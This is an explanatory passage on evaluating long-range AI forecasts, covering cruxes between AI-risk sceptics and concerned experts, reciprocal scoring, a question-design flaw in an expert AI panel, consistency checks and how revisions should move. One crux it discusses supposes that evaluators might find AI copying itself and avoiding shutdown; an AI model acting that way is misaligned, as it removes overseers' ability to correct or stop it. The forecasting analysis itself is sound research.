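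Some of the 2030 questions will be informative only if the less likely answer occurs. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts are the better forecasters rise ninefold. If he doesn't, those odds fall by only about 8%, because the two groups gave "no" almost the same probability (99% for the superforecasters and 91% for the experts).

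### Looking for cruxes

People who disagree about a forecast for 2100 can look for a crux, a question whose answer would bring their forecasts closer together. If the crux resolves in 2030, they can learn something about their disagreement 70 years before the forecast itself resolves.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by 22 people to find such questions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. The concerned group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so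 nobody will ever be able to score a forecast of such a collapse.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments don't fully explain even this small change, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

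Participants proposed questions, most of them due by 2030, and the researchers looked for the ones that would change people's minds most. The value of a question depends on three numbers from each person: the chance of a "yes", the probability of catastrophe after a "yes", and the probability after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks a "yes" has a 20% chance. A "yes" would lower this person's estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The numbers are consistent because their weighted average is the current estimate:

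0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while its absence would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

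That figure may make the crux look weaker than it is. Suppose a concerned participant gives a "yes" a 50% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, and they would update as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 25% | 0.12% | 24.9 points |
| After a "yes" | 27% | 1.02% | 26.0 points |
| After a "no" | 23% | 0.02% | 23.0 points |

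If we use 30%, the average of their two probabilities of a "yes", the expected gap is 23.9 points, which is 4% smaller than before. A "yes" would widen the gap, even though the sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise more than eightfold. But the ratio between the estimates would shrink, with the concerned participant's going from 208 times the sceptic's to 26 times. A sceptic's change of mind hardly affects a measure in percentage points, so a study of cruxes should report both the gap and the ratio.

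Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them much closer, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed. This is true only if they expect similar answers. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 40% after a "yes" and zero after a "no", but one gives "yes" a 60% chance and the other 1%. Their current estimates are 24% and 0.4%, and the answer will close the whole gap. They found no question like that in their study, where participants disagreed less about what would happen by 2030 than about what those events would mean for the risk.

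The two groups even agreed on some of the long-run future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) that AI would have very bad effects on humanity within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities are often debated, but they turned out to be weak cruxes.

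Whether peers would change their minds was a strong crux for both groups. Being influenced by peers makes sense if they have seen new evidence, but it can become circular if everyone waits for others to change their minds first.

The adviser can use the same three numbers with two experts who disagree about 2036. If they expect different laboratory results next year but would draw the same conclusion from any given result, she can wait for the results. If they expect the same results but would draw different conclusions, waiting won't help, and she should ask them to explain how they get from the results to their forecasts for 2036.

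### Scoring people by each other's forecasts

Unlike cruxes, which still depend on an earlier outcome, intersubjective scoring needs no outcome because it scores a forecast by how close it is to other people's judgments. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) describes a version in which the organiser divides forecasters with good track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most.

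The method is meant to make honesty the best strategy. If I expect the other team to research the question carefully and report what they find, I can best predict their answer by doing the same. But any shared answer can be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, the others have to do it too to win.

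Both conditions can fail. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right (with weight *a*) and about the prize for matching others (with weight *b*), and loses satisfaction with the square of her distance from each target. Her best answer is

(*a* × her own estimate + *b* × her prediction of the others' average) / (*a* + *b*)

If she expects the others to agree with her, her best answer is her own estimate. But if she believes 40%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is 17.5%, so the method rewards her for hiding most of her disagreement.

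Reciprocal scoring can also suppress private information. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make information hard to keep private. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for published articles if teammates share what they find, but not for unpublished results inside an AI company, which may be the most valuable information anyone has about AI.

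In one of two tests, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. They randomly split participants into three groups and told the first that prizes would depend on accuracy, the second on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third on chance alone. They compared the errors in each group's middle estimates with the third group's mean error. The median error was 0.53 standard deviations below that mean in the first group, 0.52 below in the second, and 0.34 below in the third, so both kinds of incentive helped by about the same amount.

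On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the people rewarded for accuracy did slightly but significantly better. But that measure is hard to interpret because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number for all five percentiles, however uncertain they were.

The experiment also didn't fully test reciprocal scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters rather than of people playing the same game, and might have expected superforecasters to be close to the truth. Equal accuracy on oil prices three weeks ahead is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

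The second test used real reciprocal scoring on a harder subject. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021, they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had read the same kinds of models and news, so they could agree and still be wrong in the same direction.

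In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at only 15%. People would probably be more tempted to misreport on a question about AI catastrophe, where they expect others to disagree with them much more.

Some evidence supports scores that don't need outcomes. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) reports that scores calculated without outcomes came close to the true Brier scores of more than 1,000 people who forecast geopolitical events over six months. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of 894 people, comparisons with other people's forecasts identified skilled forecasters more efficiently than comparisons with outcomes. This is possible because a single outcome depends heavily on luck. If an event has a 70% chance of happening,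 a good crowd might forecast 68% every time, while the outcome always counts as either 0 or 100%.

This advantage disappears when the crowd is badly wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI almost no chance of the Olympiad gold medal that it won in 2025. Intersubjective scoring against their forecasts would have penalised anyone who said 50%, although 50% was a much better forecast.

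The tournament's other intersubjective results are ambiguous for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities for every catastrophic and extinction risk. In their article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues add that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. They may be poor judges, but a group's median is also easier to predict for someone who shares it, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median is 1% and everyone guesses a number halfway between that and their own estimate. Someone who believes 1% will guess the median exactly and someone who believes 41% will miss it by 20 percentage points, whichever of them is right about the risk.

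### When a predicted vote is not a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used other people's judgments to settle a question, rather than to score forecasts on a question that can't be settled. Its first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. No official statistic will show which scenario came closest, so the organisers asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the closest at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The organisers first reported the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress, although it was a predicted share of the panel.

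These are different quantities. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

titotal, who used a similar example to explain the mistake, notes that the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The organisers score the squared distance from the true share, so she should answer 35%. If they scored the plain distance, she should answer 20%, because that is the more likely of the two results. Nor can a reader work back from her answer to her belief. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and expects 60% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, would also answer 35%.

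In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) illustrates the problem with a volcano. Forecasters are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. They should expect the true figure to be about 0% or 100%, but if forecasts are scored by their squared distance from that figure, someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should still answer 51%. The predicted share equals the probability here because the volcanologists would all agree and all be right. Judges of three long stories about AI probably won't all agree or all be right.

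Bouchard and titotal took the error to the organisers, who had corrected the report by 2 December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how panellists understood it. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster who took part admitted to misreading the question. Some of the answers behind the 23% may therefore be predictions of the share of panellists who will choose the rapid scenario, and others estimates of that scenario's probability.

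The organisers had good reason to ask about the panel, because they can't score a direct question about whether progress was "rapid" if people disagree about the answer in 2030. They also argued that the panel is a better judge than any single expert, who might call progress rapid whatever happened. They said the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

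titotal recommends asking panellists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then adding questions about the panel that organisers can score. A later survey on AI and the economy asked for the probability that each scenario would be the *most common* choice of a panel. For the panellist above, the answer is 23%, since "rapid" would win the vote only if progress were rapid. But if she thought the panel had a 10% chance of failing to recognise rapid progress, and a 20% chance of seeing it where there was none, she should answer 36%. Only the direct question reliably reveals what she believes.

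The correction doesn't address Bouchard's separate objection that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched that view. By labelling this much progress "slow", the organisers might also have led people to expect more.

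A co-author of the report replied that panellists had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. People who disagree this much about the slowest scenario will read the word "slow" differently. The organisers could measure the effect by giving a random half of the panel an extra scenario with almost no progress.

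### Checking that the numbers fit together

A forecaster's probabilities have to be consistent with each other, and the adviser can check this on the day she receives them. Suppose one of her experts gives AI a 10% chance of doing most laboratory research by 2028, 40% by 2032 and 35% by 2036. At least one number is wrong, because anything that has happened by 2032 has also happened by 2036. An event also can't be more likely than a less demanding event that it includes. As with the cruxes, the expert's probabilities after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is, have to average to the current estimate.

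If the expert changes the last figure to 45%, the forecasts are consistent. They imply that if the event hasn't happened by 2028, it has a 33% chance of happening in the next four years (30/90). If it still hasn't happened by 2032, its chance over the following four years falls to 8% (5/60). The expert may believe that AI will either succeed soon or run into a lasting obstacle. The adviser should still ask, because many people choose such figures without noticing what they imply.

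The survey on AI and the economy included several checks of this kind. Participants forecast economic growth overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. If someone expects 2%, 3% and 6% in the three scenarios, their overall forecast can't be 7%. The organisers sent inconsistent answers back to experts, who could correct or keep them, and then removed any overall forecast that still lay outside the range of that person's scenarios. For the growth forecasts, this reduced the number of economists from 69 to 64. The organisers didn't send answers back to members of the public, whose number fell from 401 to 261.

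The economists' median forecast was the same before and after. Consistency checks may therefore be more useful for judging individuals than for correcting a group's median, at least when the errors go in different directions. The organisers also flagged answers that were merely unusual, such as an effect in the opposite direction from almost everyone else's. They were right not to remove answers for being unusual, because such a forecast may be correct.

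Asking for the same probability in two formats can reveal a much larger problem. According to Bouchard, a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. Even an effect thousands of times smaller could still matter, so the adviser should ask about rare events in both formats and show the expert any conflict.

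Passing all these checks doesn't make a forecast accurate. Someone who gives every catastrophe a 0% chance in every year is perfectly consistent.

### What revisions can reveal

The adviser can also watch how forecasts change while she waits. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date on Metaculus for "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028, a shift of 492 days in 329 days. Most of that shift can be explained by the passage of time without the event alone, rather than by a serious loss of confidence.

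Suppose an event has the same chance *h* of happening every year. The chance that it still hasn't happened after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, and the median is the point where this reaches 50%:

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*)

If an event has a constant 35% chance of happening each year, its median date is 1.6 years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still 1.6 years away, so the median date is now one year later. With any constant yearly chance, the median date moves one day later for each day that passes without the event.

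A constant yearly chance would account for 329 of the 492 days by which the Metaculus median moved later, leaving 163 to explain. The median was about 596 days away at the start and 759 days away at the end. If the yearly chance is treated as constant at each point, it fell from about 35% to about 28%. That is a real change, but much smaller than a 16-month delay suggests.

Even the extra 163 days could have come without bad news about AI. A forecaster may be unsure whether AI is on a fast path, with a 60% chance of success each year, or a slow one, with a 10% chance. If she starts by thinking the two equally likely, her median is 1.9 years away. After a year without success, she should put the chance of the fast path at only 31%, since success would probably have come by then if AI were on it. Her median is now 3.4 years away, so the date she forecasts has become two and a half years later,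 although she has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. Metaculus's median could also have moved because forecasters joined or left.

A forecaster who has a particular year in mind should move her median date later by less than a day for each day that passes. If she is sure that AI will arrive in 2030 but can't tell which month, her median will stay in the middle of 2030 until that year begins. The adviser therefore needs to know the forecaster's whole probability distribution to judge a revision.

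Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to judge, because an honest forecaster can't expect hers to rise or fall on average. With a yearly chance of 35%, the probability of success within three years is 73%. After a year without success, two years remain and the probability is 58%. This drop is no sign of a mistake, because it balances the 35% chance that the probability would have gone to 100%:

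0.35 × 100% + 0.65 × 58% = 73%

An honest forecaster should also change her mind only so much. If she starts at probability *p*, the squares of all her changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Starting from 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 60%, then to 20%, 65% and 25%, has already reached 0.61. One such sequence could be chance, but if it happens on many questions, the forecaster is overreacting to news. If her changes add up to far less than expected on many questions that have since resolved, she is probably reacting too little. For example, someone who goes from 50% to 100% in five equal steps has a total of only 0.05, against an expected 0.25.

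If a forecaster's median has always been "two years away", a long wait counts against the forecast, even though the forecaster isn't necessarily being evasive. Such a forecaster gives a 50% chance of no event in each two-year period, and so only a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of six years without one. A colleague who expected a yearly chance of 5% would have given those six years a 74% chance, so the evidence favours the colleague by about six to one.

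The adviser can make future revisions easier to judge by asking each expert now what median date they would give in a year if the event still hadn't happened. Suppose an expert says 2032 today and would say 2033 in that case. If the expert instead says 2036 a year later, the adviser can ask what they learned that justifies the extra three years.
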